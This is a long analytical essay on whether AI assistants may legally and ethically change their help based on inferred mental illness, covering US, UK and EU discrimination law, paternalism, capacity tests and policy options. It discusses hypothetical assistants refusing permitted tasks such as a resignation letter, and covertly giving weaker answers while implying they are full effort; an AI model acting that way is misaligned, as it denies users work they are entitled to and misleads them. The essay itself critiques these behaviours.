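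Unlike the new parent, this user also has a right to reasonable modifications. A business must make reasonable changes to its practices when a disabled customer needs them to use the service, unless the changes would fundamentally alter what it offers. It does not have to make them for someone who is only regarded as disabled. A user whose medication makes it hard to concentrate could therefore ask for the plan in short steps. They might also ask the assistant to honour an advance directive, such as a 48-hour wait before it helps them resign. That request is less certain to succeed, because the law requires modifications that give people access to a service, and a waiting period restricts access.

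Suppose the user is manic that night, has been awake for three days and wants to remortgage their house in the morning. The assistant has evidence about this person's situation, rather than just a stereotype about their diagnosis. It could raise concerns about the timing, ask how they feel after so little sleep and still draft the plan. A discrimination claim would then be weak, because the user gets what they asked for. Refusing to draft the plan would be legally riskier for the company, although it could at least use these facts to argue that there was an actual risk.

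### Whether Title III covers an online service

All of this assumes that Title III applies to the assistant. Congress wrote the statute's list of twelve categories of "place", such as hotels, restaurants, banks and lawyers' offices, in 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act in Cyberspace* (2022), some courts have applied Title III to websites without restriction, others only to physical places, and others to websites with a connection ("nexus") to a physical business. One court dismissed claims against Facebook because the company "operates only in cyberspace", which could also be said of most assistants.

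*Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* (Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes how most federal appeals courts lean. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) adds more recent cases.

| Federal appeals court | Position on online-only businesses |
|---|---|
| First, Second and Seventh Circuits | Have indicated that Title III may cover them |
| Third and Sixth Circuits | Have indicated that a link to a physical place is necessary |
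| Ninth Circuit | Has required a link to a physical place |
| Eleventh Circuit | Has not settled how strong the link must be |

Trial courts within a circuit can also disagree. In September 2024, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that a stand-alone website is not covered, but BCLP's *Stand-Alone Website Is Not a Place of Public Accommodation* notes that other trial courts in the Second Circuit have ruled the opposite. Mondaq's *Minnesota District Court Says Web-Only Businesses Are Subject to Title III* reports that a federal court in Minnesota sided with web users when the appeals court above it had not ruled on the question.

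Courts were still split in August 2026. A Pennsylvania court dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, which registers and hosts websites, because the plaintiff had dealt with it entirely online. The court didn't let him amend the claim, since no amendment could give GoDaddy a physical place. That month, a Florida court ruled for a blind man who had sued a clothing chain over its website, but the chain had shops and didn't contest the case. Nakata concludes that the outcome depends heavily on where the plaintiff files.

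The new parent would probably lose a Title III claim against an online-only AI company in Pennsylvania and might win one in Massachusetts. If a bank with branches offered the assistant to customers applying for business loans, the claim would be much stronger nearly everywhere. The Ninth Circuit applied Title III to Domino's website and app because people used them to order from its physical restaurants.

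A user who won under Title III might gain little, because private plaintiffs can get a court order to change a practice but not damages. Many therefore also sue under state law. Reiter and Mazanec (2026), in *Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws*, report that a California appeals court held that neither the ADA nor state law covers the websites of online-only businesses. The ruling matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. However, courts might treat an assistant's refusal differently from an inaccessible website. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bans intentional discrimination by businesses, including against people they wrongly perceive as disabled, and in 2019 the state's highest court allowed a suit under it against the online payments company Square. The user would have to persuade a court that an assistant's refusal was the company's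 intentional act.

Congress could settle the question by passing a bipartisan bill, introduced in May 2025, that would apply Title III to digital services whether or not they have a physical location. Sommerfield and colleagues didn't expect the Justice Department to change its own Title III rules under the current administration.

### Hospitals and universities

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal funding, online or not, so the argument about physical places doesn't arise. Selling software to the government doesn't normally count as receiving such funding, so Section 504 probably doesn't apply to an AI company directly. It does apply to a hospital or university that takes federal money and gives its patients or students an AI assistant.

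Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and a 2024 regulation required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patient care. That regulation would be relevant if a clinic's assistant inferred that a patient had bipolar disorder and offered them fewer treatment options because of it. A patient who asked the same assistant for a business plan would have to rely on the general ban on discrimination, because the request has nothing to do with care.

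Universities offer the closest precedent for excluding someone for their own protection. In 2018, students sued Stanford, alleging that it pressured those who had been suicidal or hospitalized to take leave and move out. In the 2019 settlement, Stanford agreed to assess each student individually and to consider accommodations before requiring leave. In 2023, Yale settled a similar case brought by current students and the group Elis for Rachael. It agreed to let some students study part-time for medical reasons and made it easier to return after time away.

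In the students' complaint, as in the new parent's, an institution noticed signs of mental illness and, apparently out of concern, withdrew what the person had come for. The rules on direct threat are also similar. eCFR's *Direct threat* allows public bodies such as state universities to exclude someone who endangers others, but it doesn't mention danger to oneself. A general policy of sending suicidal students home was therefore difficult to defend.

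But the analogy is limited:

- Title III and Section 504 clearly apply to private universities with campuses and federal funding.
- The universities usually knew about a real crisis, often from a hospital admission. The assistant guessed from a few messages.
- A student who has to leave can lose their housing, friends and a year of study. The user can try another assistant within a minute.
- Both cases ended in settlements, which don't bind other courts.

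The second difference makes the assistant's position worse, because the assistant had less evidence. The third makes the harm from any one refusal much smaller, though a user who gets the same refusal from every major assistant would have a more serious complaint. In a 2018 case, the Justice Department objected to Northern Michigan University's practice of threatening to remove students who told other students about suicidal thoughts, and the university agreed to change its policy. An assistant that becomes less useful whenever someone mentions suicide could also teach people to keep quiet.

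### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, whether or not they are provided in a physical place. It defines a disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on someone's ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. "Long-term" generally means at least twelve months, but an effect that is likely to recur can also count.

The leading case on mistaken perception is Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey. No5's *Court of Appeal gives judgment in perceived disability discrimination test case* (2019) explains that Lisa Coffey was a police officer in Wiltshire whose mild hearing loss didn't affect her work. Norfolk's police force refused her a transfer because of her hearing. Both sides agreed that she wasn't disabled, but she won. According to Mondaq's *Direct Discrimination Due To Perceived Disability Of Police Officer*, the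 Court of Appeal held that the person who discriminates must believe that the other person meets every element of the legal definition of disability, but needn't think of it as a "disability". The officer who rejected Coffey had wrongly assumed that her hearing would make her unable to do front-line work.

If the assistant thinks the new parent has bipolar disorder, a lifelong condition that can seriously disrupt daily life, the inference plausibly contains all the elements of a disability. If it thinks only that they seem manic tonight, the long-term element may be missing. The American test is easier to meet in that case, because a manic episode isn't minor even when it is short.

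It is also unclear who holds the belief. In Coffey's case it was an acting chief inspector, who could give evidence. In a case about an assistant, a court might look at the company's written instructions, a stored label or the model's recorded reasoning. The Act helps the user somewhat by shifting the burden of proof. Once the user establishes facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination took place, the company has to show that it didn't.

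Coffey claimed direct discrimination, which a company can't justify. Discrimination arising from disability is a different claim, for unfavourable treatment because of something that results from a disability. A company can defend that treatment as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Lewis Silkin's *Discrimination because of a perceived disability is unlawful confirms Court of Appeal* (2019) notes that the wording of this second claim doesn't seem to cover a disability that is only perceived. The Court of Appeal left the point open.

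| Claim | Inference is wrong | Inference is right | Can the company justify its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | Possible, after Coffey | Possible | No |
| Discrimination arising from disability | Probably not available | Possible, subject to knowledge | Yes, if proportionate |
| Failure to make adjustments | Not available | Possible | It need only take reasonable steps |

When the inference is right, which claim fits depends on why the assistant refused. If it refused because it treats people with bipolar disorder as unfit to run businesses, that is direct discrimination. If it refused because the user has been awake for three days and wants to remortgage a house, it is reacting to behaviour that may result from the disorder, and the company can try to justify the refusal. The company would have to explain why drafting the plan with a warning, a less drastic way to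 protect the user, wasn't enough.

The company has a further defence to the second claim if it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, that the user was disabled. A company that never meets its users would normally find this easy to argue. It becomes much harder if the company refused the user because its own classifier had labelled the account "likely bipolar", since the company treated that label as reliable enough to act on.

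The company could fairly reply that a flag which is right only 6% of the time isn't knowledge. But the defence also fails if the company should have found out, and a flag might mean it has to ask a simple question before acting. So a flag can change the company's legal position even if the assistant never mentions it. A company might respond by deleting its flags or not creating them.

Service providers have a duty to make adjustments even when they don't know that a user is disabled, because the duty is anticipatory. They have to think in advance about what disabled people in general will need, and change practices that put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. A rule against helping with ambitious plans after midnight could disadvantage people with bipolar disorder, including those who are well. Reasonable adjustments might include having the assistant ask a question before it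 refuses, or letting the user correct its guess.

The duty to make reasonable adjustments could also favour some detection. An assistant that praises every plan may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who is manic. A user with bipolar disorder could ask for a setting that makes the assistant more critical, or lets it remember their early warning signs, and argue that this is a reasonable adjustment. This differs from detection that the user has not requested.

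### The European Union

In the EU, protection from disability discrimination in services comes largely from national law. The EU's AI Act adds a ban on AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend this effect.

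The Act probably doesn't ban refusing to write a business plan. The refusal may be insulting, but it doesn't take advantage of the user, and the new parent has no disability to exploit. If the user really is manic, it is more worrying that an assistant might encourage their plans because excited users stay longer or buy more. An assistant that inferred mania and then offered the user an expensive annual subscription would come much closer to what the Act bans.

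The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education when it uses biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Biometric data means data from people's bodies or physical behaviour. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists systems that infer emotions from written text among those outside the ban, so the ban seems not to cover an office assistant that judges from an employee's writing whether they are depressed.

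According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines treat typing patterns as biometric data but don't count fatigue as an emotion. An employer's software could therefore be illegal if it inferred sadness from the rhythm of someone's typing, but the ban wouldn't cover software that inferred sadness from the words, or tiredness from either. Words are probably better evidence of how someone feels than typing rhythm, so the ban leaves out the more revealing method.

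The guidelines aren't binding. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that other laws, including the GDPR, may still prohibit a system that falls outside the ban.

### Laws that require detection

These laws restrict what companies may do with an inference, but some American states require companies to look for suicidal users. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22602* (2025), operators can't let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year their number of referrals and their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" users' suicidal ideation, according to AGORA's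 *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, may cover general-purpose assistants. Built In's *SB 243 California companion chatbot bill* describes a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, and says that the law excludes tools for customer service or productivity. Many people use the same assistant for spreadsheets and for company. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns in *California companion chatbot bill* that the law could affect chatbots not designed mainly for social use.

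New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, it requires a protocol for identifying suicidal ideation and a notice that the companion is not human, given at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that.

The laws differ in how much inference they seem to require. California's referral duty applies when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation. A company could read this as covering only outright statements and miss the person who compares life to an overlong film. The reporting duty suggests that lawmakers expected operators to search more actively. Neither duty concerns bipolar disorder, mania or lost sleep, so neither gives the company a reason to refuse the business plan.

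The duties to detect therefore don't directly conflict with the duties not to discriminate. If a user says that they want to die and also asks for a business plan, the assistant can give them a crisis number, which they are free to ignore, and still write the plan. Discrimination law becomes relevant if the company goes further than the detection laws require, for example by ending the conversation or moving the user to a weaker model.

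Companies have an incentive to do that because users can sue under SB 243. A Title III claim over a refusal to help with a business plan would bring at most a court order, and only if the court finds that the ADA applies online. This adds to the imbalance in liability described earlier. Lawmakers could reduce it by stating that a referral satisfies the duty and that an operator must otherwise continue to provide its normal service.

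The discrimination cases described here concerned a police officer's assumption, a plasma company's written policy and universities' treatment of their students, not a chatbot's inference. The ICO's opinion on Samaritans Radar dealt with automated flags for distress, but under privacy law. A court applying the discrimination cases to an assistant would have to decide whether a model's unrecorded guess can count as the company's reason for acting. If it can't, a company could avoid liability for a guess it would have to defend if an employee had made it.

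## Whether inferred vulnerability should change an assistant's behaviour

An assistant may be wrong to treat someone differently because of a guess about their mental state, even where the law allows it. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

### Paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) starts from John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's liberty to protect other people but not to protect the adult. Mill made an exception for someone about to step onto a damaged bridge, whom a bystander may hold back if there is no time to warn them. He also excluded children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. A user in a manic episode might well be too excited to reflect, but so might anyone excited about a new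 idea.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a similar view, soft paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Others may supply information or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning, but if the choice then proves voluntary, they must respect it. Hard paternalism sometimes permits interference even with an informed, voluntary choice. A soft paternalist could ask the tide-table user about sleep and money before writing the resignation letter, while a hard paternalist could refuse to write it even for a rested, clear-headed user, just because resigning is a bad idea.

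According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, they haven't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. Many of the things an assistant might do about the letter don't interfere with anything:

| Response | Effect on the user's choice |
|---|---|
| Writes the letter and mentions the missing sleep | Informs |
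| Asks what the user will live on | Informs, if the question makes them think |
| Suggests waiting, but writes the letter if the user says no | Informs, with a slight push |
| Puts a request for unpaid leave first and the resignation below it | Nudges |
| Refuses openly | Interferes a little, since the user can write the letter alone |
| Writes a feeble letter and presents it as its best | Interferes by deceiving |
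| Messages the user's manager | Interferes a great deal |

A nudge changes how options appear, in a way that predictably affects what people choose, without removing any option.

The open refusal is a borderline case. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which a father leaves money to one child to manage for another because he doubts the second child's financial sense. The second child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say the father interfered with that child's liberty. A user may have no claim to an assistant's help either, although someone who pays for a service that writes letters for everyone else has something close to one.

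The definition also includes a condition about motive, so a refusal isn't paternalism if the company has its assistant refuse in order to avoid a lawsuit. The user is no better off than if the refusal were paternalistic.

### Capacity to decide

Soft paternalism needs some way to tell whether a person is able to make a choice. The UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has a test for this. A person lacks capacity if, at the time of the decision, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of these:

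- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision

The impairment can be temporary, so the effects of three days without sleep might count. But a diagnosis isn't enough to establish incapacity, because the Act forbids anyone to infer it merely from a condition, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. Someone with bipolar disorder might be unable to decide whether to remortgage their house one month but able to the next, and able throughout to decide whether to see a doctor.

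The tide-table user can obviously understand and communicate, but it is less clear that they can weigh the risks of their decision. They have told the assistant that money will not be a problem once people see the results, which suggests that they haven't considered failure. The assistant could ask what happens if nobody takes an interest for a year. An answer like "I have savings until next autumn and my old employer would take me back" would be good evidence that they can weigh the risks, while "That can't happen" would be evidence against it, though plenty of healthy founders would say the same. The Act also requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating them as unable to. An assistant could help by setting out a budget with and without the salary.

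Under the Act, a person can be found to lack capacity only if it is more likely than not that they do. In the earlier example, 39% of flags for psychosis or mania were correct, even with a specificity of 99.9%. If half of the correctly flagged users could still make the decision at hand, only about 20% of flagged users would lack the capacity to make it. Parliament wrote the Act with carers, doctors and courts in mind, and it probably doesn't cover an assistant declining to write a letter. Still, if a company wants to overrule users on weaker evidence than a nurse would need, it should have to explain why.

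### The argument for adapting

The case for giving a user a different answer depends on five premises:

1. The user is probably impaired.
2. The impairment affects this request.
3. The usual answer would harm them.
4. The changed answer would harm them less.
5. They would endorse the change when well.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so premises that each seem plausible are probably not all true. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a response that does little harm if the inference is wrong can be worthwhile at much lower odds. The premises therefore need to be strongest for responses that take something away from the user.

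Whether the tide-table user is probably impaired depends a lot on what "impaired" means. They are probably not manic, but they say they haven't slept for three days, and if that's true, their judgement is very likely worse than usual, whatever the cause. The assistant should act on what the user said about sleep wherever it can, since the user can correct that much more easily than a suspicion about their mind.

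The impairment must also be relevant to the request. Overconfidence is relevant to a decision to give up a salary, but not to converting tide heights from feet to metres. If an assistant becomes generally cautious after one worrying message, its caution will be unwarranted for most of the user's later requests.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to consider how likely and how reversible a harm is, and how much difference its own help makes. Help with a resignation letter makes little difference. Two hours of praise for the earthquake theory could do much more damage, so an assistant has more reason to withhold the praise than to refuse the letter.

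Changing an answer because a user seems vulnerable may not reduce harm, since a user who is refused may switch to another assistant or learn to hide the problem.

The claim that the user would endorse the change when well has some support. In the survey described earlier, most of the people with bipolar disorder who explained their views wanted others to hold them to decisions they had made while well. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from judgements that are mistaken only by somebody else's standard. Resigning before a single forecast has come true may defeat the tide-table user's own aim if they have always wanted scientists to take the method seriously. But if the assistant merely thinks a steady job matters more than science, it is applying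 its own values.

The claim that a user would endorse the assistant's changed behaviour if they were well can easily become impossible to disprove, because any objection can be treated as a sign that they are still ill. A message the user wrote last month is much better evidence of what they would endorse than the assistant's idea of their ideal self. If someone wrongly flagged as vulnerable objects, the claim is false, because they are already well and don't endorse the change.

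### Safety ratings with and without the user's circumstances

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same answer is riskier for some people than for others. They had GPT-4o write general questions about health and money based on Reddit posts, then chose six for each of eight themes, such as debt management. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness.

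Another OpenAI model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view:

| Client's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were the same in both columns, so the scores differ only because of who would act on them. For example, advice to put spare money into shares could be sensible for someone with savings but dangerous for someone who will need the money for rent.

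The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, which gave the models a chance to adapt. For the most vulnerable clients, the rating with the profile rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they'd be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Users may therefore be willing to volunteer the right facts, while models don't make enough use of them.

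This is decent evidence that one answer doesn't suit everybody, and some evidence that adapting helps. But the facts were true, came from the user, and concerned debt and illness rather than suspected mania. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 might also rate almost any answer lower when given a profile of an isolated client in debt. The study can't show how much harm comes from wrongly flagging a user as vulnerable, because no model received a false profile. Researchers could measure that by giving a model the wrong client's profile and asking experts how much worse its answer became for the client who asked.

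### Objections to adapting

The most obvious objection to changing an assistant's behaviour when a user seems vulnerable is that the evidence is weak. The best reply is to keep the changes small enough that mistakes don't matter much. This works for asking a question or adding a sentence of concern, but not for withholding information or contacting somebody.

A different objection is that the assistant may stop believing the user. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they deserve. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd later applied the idea to health care, where people may assume that illness makes a patient too confused or emotional to be reliable. Psychologists call one version of this the Martha Mitchell effect, in which a clinician mistakes an unlikely but true claim for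 a delusion. It is named after the wife of Richard Nixon's former attorney general, whom many people dismissed as unstable when she talked about wrongdoing in Nixon's circle. The Watergate scandal later proved her right about much of it.

Listeners are still entitled to allow for real unreliability. A person in a manic episode, for example, is a poor judge of how well a plan will go. The injustice begins when listeners also doubt everything else the person says. After three nights awake, the tide-table user's forecast of quick success deserves less weight, but their account of what their manager did last week deserves as much as it did before.

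Denial creates a particularly nasty version of the problem. People in a manic phase often don't realise that anything is wrong, so an assistant might treat "I'm not manic" as a further sign of mania. No answer could then clear the user. Take the earlier 15% chance that the tide-table user is manic, and suppose that 80% of manic users would deny it and 98% of other users would. After a denial, the probability is

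(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.98) = 0.126

If a user denies being manic, the probability that they are manic falls slightly, to about 13%. A denial could raise the probability only if manic users denied being manic more often than other users do, and nearly all other users would deny it. Those who favour adapting the assistant's behaviour are right that a denial proves very little, but it can't be treated as evidence of mania.

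Disability advocates also speak of the dignity of risk. Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, argued in 1972 that protecting people from every ordinary risk denies them part of a normal life. Healthy people often leave good jobs for bad ideas without having to justify the decision. If only users who seem ill have to justify themselves, they get less room to fail than others. One can reply that there is little dignity in taking a risk because you can't see it. This is a good argument for making sure the tide-table user has seen the risk, and perhaps for a short delay, but not for overruling them once they have seen it.

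A doctor who overrules a patient normally has to examine them, keep records and answer to a regulator if the decision was wrong. A company whose assistant makes a similar judgement about a user usually has none of these duties toward them. Nor does a friend, who may say "I'm worried about you" but may not secretly manage someone's treatment. If a company wants to go further than a friend may, it could take on some of a clinician's duties, for example by letting users see and challenge what it has recorded about them and having a qualified person review the case.

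### Four policies

A developer could avoid judging individuals by having the assistant give everyone the same careful answer. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests choosing the answer by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best single response to all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people have the tide-table conversation, and 150 of them are manic. If the assistant writes the letter without comment, those 150 get no warning. If it refuses, the 850 who aren't manic lose the help they asked for, and the other 150 can still write the letter themselves. If it writes the letter and adds an honest sentence about sleep, everyone spends a few seconds reading a sentence that 850 of them don't need. If only one in ten of the manic users waited a day because of it, that would still be 15 people.

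The constitution allows Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could misuse them, but that rule concerns harm to others. When the risk falls on the user, the constitution gives more weight to the user's autonomy. Applying the one-in-a-million rule to self-harm would mean refusing to discuss medicine doses with anyone.

The exercise of imagining everyone who might send the same message works less well as the context grows, because fewer people fit it. Many people ask for a resignation letter, but far fewer do so after two thousand words about earthquakes and three days awake. If the context includes a year of stored chats, the imagined crowd might be one person, and the policy would again be a judgement about an individual. The exercise is still useful because it requires a reply that the healthy members of the crowd could read without feeling insulted.

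An assistant can address some of this by asking the user for more information instead of assuming, but people who want a letter written don't want to be interviewed first. In its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to make a reasonable attempt when a request leaves minor details open, and to try to avoid asking more than one question per reply. A single question about sleep is probably justified before drafting a resignation letter, but would be tiresome before giving a recipe. The question should be about a fact, because users tend to answer "Are you manic?" with a denial, which gives the assistant almost no information.

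Under a graded policy, the assistant responds more strongly as it becomes more confident that the user is vulnerable and as the stakes rise. This resembles the Mental Capacity Act, which permits a carer to restrain someone who lacks capacity only if restraint is necessary to prevent harm and is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. In principle, a graded policy makes the best use of the evidence, but it needs probabilities that a developer has checked against real outcomes, and nobody has such probabilities for mania in chats. A graded policy is also the easiest to apply without the user noticing.

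Finally, users can set their own preferences, including the advance instructions described earlier. This is the most respectful policy, but it is also the least complete, because someone heading for a first manic episode would have had no reason to set preferences. Preferences may not remove the need for inference either. Anthropic's constitution lets users who only want to vent tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only "if risk indicators are absent", and Claude has to judge whether they are.

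| Policy | If the suspicion is wrong | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Same careful defaults | The user reads an unnecessary sentence | The user gets a mild warning |
| Ask before assuming | The user answers an unnecessary question | The answer may reveal the problem or hide it |
| Graded response | The user may get a worse answer | Protection depends on the model's confidence |
| User's own preferences | Nothing changes unless the user asked for it | Protection depends on earlier planning |

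These policies combine quite well. An assistant can apply careful defaults to everyone, ask a question before decisions that are hard to undo, and let the user's own instructions override both outside an emergency. Grading responses by inferred vulnerability is safest when the assistant adjusts how much concern it expresses, and most dangerous when it adjusts how much help it gives.

### Companies, clinicians and disability advocates

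*Claude's Constitution* says Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone decides on "a risky personal venture", Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. The tide-table user's case is close to this. The constitution also tells Claude to consider how vulnerable people are, but its example is a default for a whole setting, which doesn't require a guess about any particular person. Claude should be more careful in consumer apps, where vulnerable people are more likely to turn up, than when a developer is testing the model. Anthropic's prompts go further, as described earlier, because some of their rules tell Claude to withhold information from users who show signs of distress.

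OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec gives inference a larger role. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Inferring what someone wants is different from inferring whether they are ill, though a model may use the same stored chats for both. OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address while remaining faithful to human intent. If a user's intentions may have changed with their mood, it is hard to decide which intentions the model should follow.

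Clinicians have no single position on assistants, and those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed. Many clinicians and disability advocates also disagree sharply on the underlying issue of who may overrule whom. In 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that states should stop taking decisions away from people because of impaired mental capacity and should instead support them in making their own. It objected to capacity tests like the one in English law partly because they rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed accurately. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's approach could deprive severely ill people of treatment and so undermine their other rights.

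That dispute is about courts and hospitals, and mostly about compulsion. An assistant that sets out a budget, asks about sleep and then writes the letter is supporting a decision, and neither side opposes that kind of support. The committee's doubt about reading minds applies even more strongly to software that has only the user's words to go on.

### Changing answers without saying so

An assistant can change its answer openly or covertly. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to decline without giving its reasons, but Claude must make it clear when it isn't fully helping. It should never deliberately produce weaker work while implying that this is its best. A deliberately weakened resignation letter would break this rule, and so would a marathon plan that leaves out the distances without saying so because the user once mentioned skipping meals.

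The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes degrees of openness in influence. Students in a cafeteria with the salad at eye level can see where the food is without knowing that someone put it there to influence them. A cigarette warning is more open because its purpose is obvious, and a notice that also explains how the influence works is more open still. The runner with the vague plan is in roughly the same position as the students, because the runner can see that the distances are missing but can't tell why.

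An assistant can tell a user why it has changed its behaviour without stating a diagnosis. This responds to people who defend covert changes on the ground that honesty could do harm. Telling a frightened user that they seem psychotic, for example, might confirm their fear that the assistant is watching them. The assistant can give only the reason, as in, "I've left out distances because you said you've been skipping meals." The user can then explain that they were fasting before a blood test. A covert change gives a wrongly flagged user no chance to correct the mistake, and most flagged users may be wrongly flagged.

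Openness may also have fewer drawbacks than developers fear. The encyclopedia cites a study of decisions about end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after researchers told them it was meant to influence them. That study didn't involve people who were manic or psychotic, so it is only weak evidence about them.

By one test, a covert influence limits a person's autonomy if it would stop working once they found out about it and rejected it. Moving a user to a more cautious model without telling them could easily limit autonomy in this way, because some users would switch straight back if they knew. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which presents the Spec as a public framework for how its models should behave, argues that fairness requires people to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is". Publishing a rule about sensitive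 conversations partly meets this requirement, but it doesn't let a particular user know when the rule has been applied to them.

An assistant might also use what it has inferred to choose its arguments. Askell and Carlsmith permit Claude to appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but forbid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If the assistant wants the tide-table user to wait before resigning, it could say that a dated forecast that comes true would persuade more people than a resignation would, which is a good reason for anyone. It could instead say that someone with so rare a mind owes it to the world to sleep first. This might well persuade someone who is manic, but it would do so by feeding the grandiosity that makes the resignation dangerous.

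Good intentions don't make the flattery acceptable, and they are a poor guide to what counts as manipulation. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, people on the left and the right tended to approve of nudges that served their own politics and object to the same kind of nudge when it served the other side's. A developer who is sure that users should keep their jobs may likewise excuse an assistant that flatters them into staying. Using the same method on the same weakness to sell a subscription would be worse.

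An assistant could check itself by asking whether it would be willing to tell the user why it chose an argument. For example, "I mentioned the forecast because it's the best evidence you could have" is a reason it could give openly.

### The resignation letter

An assistant that uses the same careful defaults for everyone writes the resignation letter and adds that a resignation can be hard to take back, so it may be worth rereading the letter after some sleep. It doesn't mention mania. If the user sends the letter anyway, the assistant has at least not pretended to agree with the plan.

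Suppose a user who says they haven't slept for three days asks an assistant to write a letter. An assistant that asks before assuming starts with "How are you feeling after three days without sleep?" If the user says they are exhausted, it suggests sleeping first and offers to write the letter now or tomorrow. If they say they have never felt better, it says that feeling wonderful on no sleep can be a sign that something is wrong, suggests telling someone who knows them well, and asks whether they still want the letter. If they tell it to mind its own business, it writes the letter, because not answering isn't a symptom.

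A graded response depends on what else the user has said. With only the original exchange, confidence is low and the stakes are fairly high, so the assistant writes the letter and states its concern once, plainly. It should express stronger concern if the user adds that a previous episode began like this and that they are moving their savings tonight. It might suggest setting a budget and calling their sister before it writes the letter, but leave the decision to them. If the user says they are about to drive four hours to the coast to take measurements, the assistant should urge them not to, because they could endanger other people on the road, and even Mill would accept that as a reason to stop them.

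Under a policy of following the user's own preferences, the reply depends on what the user has asked for. If the user wrote the note described earlier, the assistant reminds them of it and has them wait 48 hours. If the user has asked for no comments on their health, the assistant provides only the letter, except in an emergency. If the user has set no preferences, the assistant has to use one of the other policies.

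Of these replies, only the one that follows the user's own note holds back the letter, and a manic user can get around that one too. The others would cause at most a minute's delay for a user who was merely excited and had perhaps exaggerated about the three days.
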